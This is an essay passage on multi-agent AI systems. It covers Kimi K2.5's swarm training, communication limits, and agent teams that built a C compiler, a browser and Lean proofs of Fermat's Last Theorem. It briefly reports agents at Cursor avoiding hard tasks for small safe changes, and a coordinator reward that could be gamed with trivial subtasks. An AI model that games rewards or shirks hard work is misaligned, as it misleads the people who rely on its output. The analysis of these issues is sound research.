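### Predicting the best structure

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and several measures of coordination. On combinations left out of the fitting, it picked the best of the five structures 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a formula based only on the model's ability and 20% for random guessing. It was much worse at predicting the success rate, explaining about 37% of the variation, and a simpler formula without the measures of coordination explained 36%. The combinations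 left out came from the same six benchmarks as those used in the fitting. On a new benchmark, the formula's predictions of success were weak.

None of the predictors measures whether a task is decomposable. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score meant to reflect sequential dependence, but Finance-Agent and PlanCraft scored almost the same (0.41 and 0.42) despite their opposite results. The researchers attribute the opposite results to decomposability, which they judged by reading the records of the runs.

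Kim and colleagues' own data suggest another explanation, which is that teams may help less when a single agent already does well. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, a rule that held for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The single agent scored 35% on Finance-Agent and 57% on PlanCraft, so the benchmark that divides well also had more room for improvement. However, the term behind this rule was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six benchmarks. The rule also doesn't fit every benchmark. The decentralized team gained 6% on WorkBench even though the single agent already scored 63%, and no team gained much on BrowseComp-Plus or Terminal-Bench even though the single agent scored only 32% and 34%. Decomposability probably matters, but a good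 test would need a divisible benchmark that single agents do well on and a sequential one that they do badly on.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell as teams grew. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams that build web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising in larger teams, and neither figure measures how well the applications worked.

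### Critical steps in the Kimi K2.5 swarm

In these experiments, a team had to divide the task whether or not this made sense. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained a coordinator to decide for itself. Its model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can create up to 100 sub-agents for one task, an arrangement the company calls an agent swarm. The coordinator works in stages. In each stage it either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents and waits for all of them to finish. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) defines the length of a run as

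critical steps = sum over stages of (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent).

Suppose the coordinator spends one step on a plan and one step starting four sub-agents, which take 12, 9, 20 and 7 steps. It spends another step starting two more to check doubtful points, which take 5 and 8, and writes the answer in one step. The agents take 65 steps in total, but the critical steps are 1 + (1 + 20) + (1 + 8) + 1 = 32. If the coordinator divides the 20-step search evenly between two sub-agents, the slowest in that stage takes 12 steps and the critical steps fall to 24, whereas dividing the seven-step search instead leaves them at 32.

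Critical steps therefore measure the span of the plan the coordinator chose. The task itself may require a shorter chain of dependent steps, because a better plan may exist. Even with the same division of work, a check that needs only the results of the seven-step search could start before the 20-step search finishes.

Moonshot trained the coordinator by reinforcement learning and kept the sub-agents fixed, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which agent was at fault. The reward was

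reward = λ₁ × *r*(parallel) + λ₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The last term rewards the quality of the answer. The first rewards creating sub-agents, because an untrained coordinator tended to do everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. That term alone would encourage the coordinator to start sub-agents needlessly, so the second term rewards only subtasks that the sub-agents complete. A coordinator could still collect both rewards by handing out many trivial subtasks, so Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the answer. It also limited the critical steps in each run, so splitting a task helped only if it shortened the slowest branch. This limit doesn't discourage waste in the other branches, since a pointless sub-agent doesn't count toward it if it finishes before the slowest one.

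On WideSearch, a benchmark that asks for many facts from many sources, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The saving grew with the target score, because the single agent's time roughly quadrupled as the target rose from 30% to 70%, while the swarm stayed fast. The report presents these figures as execution time, but Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, describes them as savings in critical steps that translate into "up to" 4.5 times less waiting. The announcement also mentions an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which is a fivefold speedup. This is far below the hundredfold speedup that 100 sub-agents would ideally give. Amdahl's law would suggest such a shortfall because the coordinator has to plan and combine results, though the tests may have used fewer than 100 sub-agents.

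The swarm also raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are very hard to find. But a single agent that discarded its old history when its context filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, so about four fifths of the gain there was possible without sub-agents. The swarm's largest remaining advantage, 16.7 points, was on Moonshot's own benchmark of very large searches, downloads and documents, which the company built to suit parallel work.

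*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi's the clearest published example of such a reward, but adds that Moonshot has disclosed too little for others to reproduce the training. According to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, the next version allows 300 sub-agents and raises the step limit from 1,500 to 4,000.

### How much the agents have to tell one another

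A count of critical steps ignores how much the coordinator has to read when a sub-agent reports back. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) worked out how much agents must communicate on three kinds of task. Their model divides an input of *N* items equally among *w* agents. Each agent is a transformer that can write reasoning and exchange messages one token at a time.

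On any task, a team can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor, because one agent could do every member's work in turn. If a fixed number of messages is enough however large the input and the team, a single agent can already solve the task in a fixed number of steps. A team can therefore save a growing amount of time only by communicating more.

In retrieval, the agents look for one fact, such as a person's phone number in a long directory. Each agent searches its own part, and the one that finds the number reports it. This takes a fixed number of steps and one message. A transformer can look up a fact in a single step, so the team is no faster than one agent, but it can handle a directory too long for one agent's context. The pattern resembles the BrowseComp result, where most of the swarm's advantage disappeared once a single agent could manage its context.

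Teams save the most time on state tracking, the problem of the shuffled cups. Suppose 32 agents share 1,024 swaps. Each works out how its 32 swaps would rearrange the cups, without knowing what order they were in beforehand. The agents then combine their results in pairs, over five rounds. This takes about 37 steps instead of 1,024, and about one message per agent. With *N* swaps and *w* agents, the time is roughly *N*/*w* + log *w*, the total work stays proportional to *N*, and no method can do much better.

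In multi-hop reasoning, each answer determines the next question, as in "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" The archive search is another example, since each record names the next. If ten agents share the records, the agent that holds the current one announces the next name, and all ten look for it. Following 200 records takes about 200 rounds and 200 messages, so the team saves no time. It also does more work, since ten agents search in every round. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a team cannot reduce the number of messages and can reduce the number of rounds by at most a logarithmic factor.

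An agent can summarise a run of cup swaps before it knows where the cups are, but it can't tell which archive records matter until it has the name. Both tasks look like chains, and a benchmark designer might label both "sequential", which is a reason to doubt broad labels such as "sequential planning" for PlanCraft.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the methods on two Llama models, with the communication pattern written in advance. On problems that required tracking a single bit, combining results in pairs beat a majority vote among agents that each saw the whole input, especially on long inputs. Passing the question from agent to agent also generally beat a vote on multi-hop questions, though not always when there were only four hops. When there were many messages, the agents wasted tokens repeating the question and explaining the procedure, so real communication uses more tokens than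 the theory assumes.

### Longer attempts and more attempts

Many agents can work on a task without dividing it, either by voting or by each attempting the whole task and keeping any attempt that passes a test. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that voting is a poor substitute for sequential work on the single-bit problem. If the length of each voter's chain of reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the number of voters must grow exponentially with some power of the input length.

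*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared longer attempts with more attempts in two agent evaluations. Across a whole set of tasks, the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token limit per attempt. On a single task, however, an agent tends to need about the same number of tokens each time it succeeds, so its chance of success stays low up to that threshold and then rises quickly. The linear trend appears when an evaluation contains tasks with many different thresholds.

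Suppose a task typically takes an agent four million tokens, and the logarithm of the number of tokens needed follows a bell curve. Ten million tokens can be used for either one attempt or ten attempts of one million each.

| Typical variation between attempts | One attempt of 10 million | Ten attempts of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.5 | 99% | 0.3% |
| A factor of 4 | 75% | 82% |

One of the ten short attempts will probably be lucky if the variation is large, but Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is small, in which case all ten will almost certainly stop too early.

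This finding concerns repeated attempts at a whole task, so it doesn't show whether the tasks contain long irreducible chains or how well they would divide. An agent translating sixty labels one by one would also need about the same number of tokens each time, and would fail every attempt that stopped after ten labels. A team that divided the labels would finish easily, because its members would not all start from the beginning.

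The full evaluation gave each model five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, or up to about 27 billion tokens per model. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using just 20 runs that stopped at one million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could do, so evaluators can't replace long runs with cheaper short ones.

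### Anthropic's research system and Cognition's coding agent

In June 2025, two companies gave developers seemingly opposite advice. One of them, Anthropic, described the system behind its Research feature, in which a lead agent plans a search and several sub-agents carry out parts of it in parallel. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* (2025), a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests.

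Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, warned in its post "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that in 2025 "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems" (quoted in Floyd, *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*). In the post's example, two agents built different parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird, but they couldn't see each other's work and the parts didn't match. Giving both agents the full task didn't solve the problem. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, compares the loss of information between agents to a game of telephone.

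The two companies disagreed less than their headlines suggest. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* lists tightly interdependent tasks such as coding among the weaknesses of Anthropic's system. Anthropic's sub-agents mostly read, and LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* explains the difference by saying that reading is easier to divide than writing. Two agents can both be right about the different web pages they read, but when they write parts of one program, their small decisions about style or data formats can conflict even if each is sensible.

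Later evidence supports Anthropic's view that research divides well, but casts doubt on the size of the gain. Token use accounted for 80% of the variation in Anthropic's results, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The 90.2% gain may therefore largely reflect a bigger token budget. When Kim and colleagues tried to hold the budget fixed, the best team improved on a single agent by only 9% on BrowseComp-Plus, the closest of their benchmarks to web research. Some research tasks benefit much more, as the 81% gain on Finance-Agent shows.

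On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents scored 2% to 15% lower than a single agent. This is weak support for Cognition's view, because they tested each combination of model and agent structure on only 20 bugs, which makes each score uncertain by about 20 percentage points. Fixing one bug also leaves little work to divide among agents. Teams of agents have since built whole compilers, which the advice of 2025 gave little reason to expect.

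Cognition changed its position in April 2026, announcing that it now used several agents in a few specific ways (Cognition, 2026). It says the arrangements that work are those where extra agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists three such arrangements: a small, fast model can consult a larger one on difficult points, a manager can delegate parts of a large job, and one agent can review code that another has written.

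The reviewer starts without the history of the agent that wrote the code. According to gu-log, it finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Withholding that history goes against the earlier advice to share as much context as possible, but a reviewer that had read the first agent's reasoning might repeat its mistakes. The figures don't show how many of the bugs a single agent would have found by spending the same number of tokens checking its own work.

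Delegation is harder to reconcile with a single writer. Devin can now divide a large job among several copies of itself, each working in its own virtual machine. The copies can't overwrite one another's files while they work, but they can still make incompatible decisions, which the Devin managing them has to find when it combines their work.

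## Compilers and proofs built by teams of agents

A team of agents can automatically catch many conflicts between its members' decisions if it has a test that every member can run, or an exact statement of what each part must do. In 2026, teams of agents relied on such checks to write a compiler and computer-checked proofs of two famous theorems. Another team wrote most of a web browser with much weaker checks.

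### Sixteen agents and one kernel

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote one for the C language in two weeks. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access, and their nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

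No agent was in charge. Each had its own copy of the code and claimed a job by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the version control system made the second choose another. An agent that finished a job merged its changes with the other agents' and removed its claim. A new session then started, with no memory except the progress notes in the project. The average session cost about $10 and, if all 16 agents ran for the whole two weeks, lasted a little under three hours.

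At first the work was easy to divide, because the test suites contained hundreds of independent tests and each agent could pick a different failing one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which Carlini calls "one giant task". Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents did no better than one.

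Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If that kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the agent could switch more files to GCC and try again until it found the file that caused the failure.

Suppose the kernel has 2,000 files, the new compiler miscompiles 20 of them, each because of a different bug, and each agent tests a random 100. A set of 100 contains one bad file on average, and an agent can find it by halving the set about seven times. If each of the 16 agents finds one of the 20 bad files at random, together they find about 11 different bugs, whereas previously they all found the same one.

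The bugs in this example don't depend on one another. The agents had to find them in order only because the kernel failed at the first one, which hid the rest, just as the program with five wrong settings stopped at the first. GCC shortened this sequence by letting agents find other bugs without fixing the first, but it didn't reduce the number of bugs to fix.

Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the division was imperfect. In the example, a random set of 100 files includes both files in a given pair only about once in 400 tries. After every file worked on its own, Carlini needed a further search to find these pairs.

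Other problems remained however many agents there were, because even an easily divided project can contain a piece that none of them can do. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it relies on GCC for this stage. The programs it produces are also less efficient than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations without fully succeeding, and new features often broke existing ones.

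### Cursor's browser and the schemes that failed

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried a larger team of agents on a less exact task, building a web browser. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that hundreds of agents worked for almost a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

Earlier arrangements had failed. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three would have. Amdahl's formula gives a two- to threefold speed-up for twenty agents if between 30% and 47% of the work has to go through one agent at a time.

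Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid hard tasks and make small, safe changes instead. No agent took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

The arrangement that worked gave planners, workers and a judge separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and sometimes started more planners for particular areas. Each worker did one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, the judge decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between workers, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

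Carlini's agents also had equal status and used locks, so neither feature is enough to explain Cursor's failures. One difference is that his agents claimed each job in a separate file, so a claim on one job didn't hold up the others. They also had a list of failing tests, which gave each agent a definite job and showed when that job was done. In Cursor's system, planners had to supply the jobs.

The browser was less finished than the compiler. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison noted that it displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, but with badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon (post reproduced in Conffab, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026).

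### Proving a theorem before its lemmas

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A large proof consists of many smaller results, called lemmas, which may depend on long chains of other lemmas. Much of the work can happen at the same time despite these dependencies.

An agent that uses a lemma needs its exact statement but not its proof. Suppose a theorem depends on a chain of 100 lemmas, each using the one before. If somebody has written all 100 statements in Lean, 100 agents can start at once, each proving its lemma on the assumption that the previous one is true. When the last agent finishes, the whole chain is proved. The span of writing the proofs is the time the slowest one takes, even though the logical chain still has 100 links.

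*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind *The Horizon Gap*) describes a platform built around this idea. Each statement is a separate item that nobody can change once it is published. A proof may import statements that are still unproved, and the platform records which ones. When agents have proved all of them, the platform marks the theorem that relies on them as proved too. An agent can therefore work on a lemma without downloading the theorem that needs it.

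Separating statements from proofs also removes a delay. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Earlier teams of agents had to merge their changes through a single queue, which became their bottleneck.

The method depends on the statements being right. When agents worked on the sensitivity conjecture, one built a proof on a statement that another then disproved. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected statement completed that part of the proof. A statement can also be true but mean something different from what its author intended, which Lean can't detect. Chen and colleagues therefore have people check the main theorem, its definitions and the most important lemmas before work starts. Agents can add other lemmas freely, because a badly chosen one wastes effort but can't make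 a false theorem pass.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than two. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked version in 11 days. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University developed Prove2Me, directed the agents. Their proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files, and about 13 million lines of Lean.

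The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, where a shared graph of statements stored that state externally and showed every agent what was still open. Anthropic says that this helped with both the agents' failing memory and parallel work.

The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents worked far out of logical order. On the ninth day they had all 16 steps of one part of the argument, but these relied on a foundational result that no agent had yet proved. Two of the deepest parts of the proof remained incomplete until the end. At 10 p.m. on the eleventh day the platform accepted the last open statement, and within the same minute it marked both parts and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

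If 50 agents worked around the clock, the average theorem took about 27 minutes of one agent's time. The agents often overestimated how long the harder parts would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan gave one to three weeks for the rest of an argument that they finished that evening. On the tenth day, an agent completed a step marked "weeks" in a little over two hours, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the difficult part.

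Agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Nobody had yet written a proof that relied on the lemma. Without the second check, any proofs built on it would have needed repair.

Combining the proofs was comparatively quick. The platform had checked each proof only against the statements it used, so the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. Two independent checking programs then accepted the result.

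The agents saved time by not agreeing on a common set of small lemmas, but this made the proof harder to maintain. In its own later assessment of the proof, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated one from another file word for word, and that about a fifth of the lines were copies. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. When Lean was later upgraded, 19% of the proof files had to be repaired individually.

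### The classification of finite simple groups

The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to write it in Lean, in about 43.1 million lines.

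According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, Axiom's system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. These tasks would average more than 110,000 lines each, longer than the whole C compiler, so the agents must have divided them much further.

Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a claim in a 1986 paper turned out to be false. Huxiu reports that Axiom then worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and closed the gap with a new theorem that drew on Solomon's work from 1976. Gaps like this limit how much exact statements can help, because agents can prove later results from a false lemma, but those proofs are useless until somebody finds a true replacement strong enough to support them.

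### Estimating the work and span of a large proof

A separate project on the same classification published enough figures for a rough estimate. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (*FormaTheoria*, 2026) spent about seven months on several major components, ending with the Bender–Suzuki theorem. The theorem depends on 30,298 of the project's definitions and theorems, which are called declarations in Lean. The longest chain of dependencies has 458 links, connecting 459 declarations.

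Three assumptions turn these counts into work and span:

- every declaration takes the same effort;
- work on a declaration starts only when everything it uses is finished;
- the agents know the whole graph from the start.

The work is then 30,298 units and the span is 459, so a team of any size could be at most 66 times as fast as one agent. If each unit took an hour (a fourth assumption, made only to give a sense of scale), one agent would need about three and a half years and an unlimited team would need 19 days. A team of 66 agents on a greedy schedule would need at most 38 days.

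Most of the graph is shallow. About 29% of the declarations use nothing else from the project, and half are at most two links above such a declaration. The graph also has a long, narrow part, with exactly one declaration at each depth from 342 to 360. Contrary to a caution from Nie and colleagues, the counts alone prove that these 19 declarations form a single chain. A declaration at depth 351, for example, must by definition use one at depth 350, and there is only one. Every declaration deeper than 360 relies on all 19.

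None of the first three assumptions is quite right. The effort was very uneven, since the longest run lasted more than nine days, used 3.5 billion tokens and had to compress its history 606 times. If that run could not have been divided, the project needed at least nine days.

The second assumption overstates the span if the statements exist in advance. Agents could then prove all 459 declarations in the chain at the same time, except for definitions needed to write the other statements. The graph also describes only the proof the agents found, just as critical steps describe only the plan a coordinator chose. A different proof might have a shorter chain.

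The third assumption makes the span too short. People supplied three books, and the agents found they needed twelve more books and papers, which accounted for about two thirds of the pages they consulted. An agent often learned that it needed a result only when it tried to prove something else, and then had to wait for that result. This adds interaction depth that the finished graph doesn't show.

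In a controlled test on selected targets, working in parallel made proof construction 4.2 times as fast, far below the theoretical limit of 66 for the whole project. This may be because the test had fewer agents or a narrower graph. The system also pauses all other work whenever an agent reconciles two incompatible definitions, which limits the speed-up in the same way as Cursor's lock.

### What people supplied

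| Project | What defined the goal | What checked the pieces | Who divided the work | What people did during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | The C language, compatibility with GCC and an outline of the design | Test suites, existing programs and GCC | The agents, except for the kernel | Carlini improved the tests and found a way to divide the kernel |
| Browser | A request for a browser built from scratch | A judge agent after each cycle | Planner agents | Nothing |
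| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line of Lean and a published proof | Lean and reviewing agents | The agents | Occasional priorities and encouragement |
| Finite simple groups | The published proof and an initial blueprint | Lean | Axiom's system | Staff directed the agents, and specialists helped with a gap |

The last column leaves out what people did beforehand. Carlini says most of the effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Lin reports that getting agents to coordinate well took extensive experiments with the prompts. In the Fermat project, people wrote no mathematics during the run except the one-line goal, but the agents could build on Lean's main library and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

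### Many short tasks, or unusually exact ones

These projects can be read as mostly collections of short tasks, as Cotra's argument about long projects would predict. The sessions that produced the compiler averaged less than three hours, and the average theorem in the Fermat proof may have taken half an hour. On this reading, agents that can reliably do a few hours of work can already complete very large projects.

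Averages understate how hard this was, because a project's hardest pieces also have to be finished. One agent in the Fermat run had to write a 7,300-line proof, and the longest run in FormaTheoria lasted nine days. No session produced 16-bit code that was small enough.

The other reading is that people chose projects that already had exact specifications and automatic checks. The compiler had GCC and its test suites, and the mathematicians had published their proofs long before. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In November, Axiom formalized another existing text, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry (Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*). Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, reviewed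 the C compiler and concluded that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming a natural task for AI, while design matters more (summarised in Willison, 2026).

The browser fits this reading too. Willison had predicted that existing tests of web standards would be the "cheat code" for building a browser, but Lin mentions no such tests in Cursor's experiment, and the browser only partly worked. This is weak evidence, because the browser and compiler projects also differed in the models used, their size and the time the agents had.

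The two readings are compatible, because an exact check can turn a long chain into several short tasks. The same 16 agents could not divide the work on the kernel until they could use GCC to test a few files at a time. The Fermat agents lost their way until they had a shared graph of exact statements. The goal stayed the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the agents could approach it.

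The Fermat comparison is less clear than the kernel one, since Prove2Me also made compiling faster and let agents search for existing results. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on two consumer subscriptions wrote 151,000 lines of Lean for one textbook, while an earlier system used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 to write 130,000 lines for another. The six agents also ran on newer models and the books differed, so the figures don't show how much the platform contributed.

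A better test would have the same agents write a large program with and without a reference version, or with and without its test suite. If they did nearly as well without these aids, the work must have been divisible from the start. Nobody seems to have tried this at the scale of the compiler. In the compiler project, the agents did best on what the tests measured directly. Their code was reasonable but well below an expert's standard, and one of the 16 agents was assigned to remove duplicate functions that the others had written.

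## Research jobs inside AI companies, and the work that joins tasks together

The agents that wrote the compiler and the proofs had a fixed goal and exact checks. Researchers at AI companies also give agents many jobs without either, such as finding out why a training run has slowed down or deciding whether to follow up an odd result with a second experiment. In 2026 three companies published figures on how well agents do such jobs.

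### What the companies count

OpenAI published its first measurements in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), and more in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In September it grouped the tasks researchers had given to coding agents by the estimated time a person would need, whereas METR times people on at least some of its tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

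According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

The kind of task made a bigger difference than its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Someone monitoring a run may watch it for days but can usually judge its current state without remembering much from earlier checks. The parts of a serving system constantly affect one another. Dependency between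 steps could therefore explain the gap, but so could length, if the monitoring jobs were shorter.

Over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced at the same time that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

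*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, reports that AI had automated some components of AI research at Google DeepMind but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That person may have contributed only a sentence of guidance, so the 88% is not a failure rate for agents. The other 12% may also be mostly small changes.

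Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, and counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The Rundown AI also reports METR's outside assessment that Anthropic's models improved on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

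### Twelve minutes or a working week

In May 2025, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. That month, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI had not automated more of the work that takes people less than an hour, such as writing emails. Naam quantified a similar puzzle in a November 2026 essay on AI charts.

Naam used the data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which their agents succeed 80% of the time, and compared the estimates with a prediction from benchmarks. The prediction takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and converts it to a task length in hours on METR's scale. For the strongest models on September 1, the prediction is 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google. These ratios imply estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI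 and nine minutes for Google.

OpenAI's published success rates lead to a similar result. If we take the geometric mean of each band as its midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March. In October, the horizons are 2.2 hours and 16 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. This agrees with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts predicted. But the 80% figure is an extrapolation to tasks far shorter than those in the two bands, and it is sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If the October rate for the shorter tasks were 44% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be nine minutes, and if it were 48%, the horizon would be 26 minutes.

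The benchmark side of the comparison is even less certain. The horizon reported in November was about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, then the figure to compare with OpenAI's 12 minutes is about four hours, and the ratio is 20 rather than 133. Naam's own ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when the conversion matches the models in the companies' data.

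METR's and OpenAI's human times may also assume different amounts of context. METR's times come from people who are new to each task, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* suggests that people with realistic amounts of context might be more than twice as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who already knows the code, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could count as six hours or more in METR's suite.

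Naam's critics have objected that some real tasks may be impossible. A researcher can ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for the cause of a fault that left no trace. If more than a fifth of requests were like this, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

How human help is treated probably matters most. Nobody can help an agent in METR's tests, and OpenAI's November rates likewise count only tasks that agents finished alone. But METR has to write instructions complete enough for an agent to work without help, whereas a researcher can leave things out and answer questions later. If half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, then agents and researchers together succeeded at about 70% of all tasks of that length, and their joint 50% horizon was probably above eight hours.

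Naam's comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that agents need a person much sooner in real research than their benchmark horizons suggest, but it doesn't show that METR's chart is wrong by a factor of 33 or 133.

### What a researcher does between the tasks

Researchers correct plain mistakes, but much of their help is probably integration work, which means dividing a project, fitting the pieces together and keeping them consistent. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new filter for training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic.

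The researcher first has to choose this project over others that could use the same computers, without knowing how any will turn out. The researcher then divides the work among three agents. One will write the filter, another will train one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and the third will build the arithmetic test. This division is good if the agents can make most of their decisions without consulting one another.

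Each agent then needs some context. The one building the test should know which websites the training data came from, because a model could recall the answers to questions copied from those sites. The researcher has known which sites were used for months and may not think to mention them.

Halfway through, the filter turns out to remove half of the data. The agent that wrote it has followed its instructions, and the agent training the models gets no error message. But one model will now train on half as much text as the other, so the comparison is no longer fair. Somebody has to notice the problem in the filtering job and change the training job to account for it.

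When all three agents have completed their tasks, the model trained on filtered data scores two points higher. The researcher still has to judge whether two points is more than the usual variation between training runs, whether the filter caused the gain, and whether the result answers the original question.

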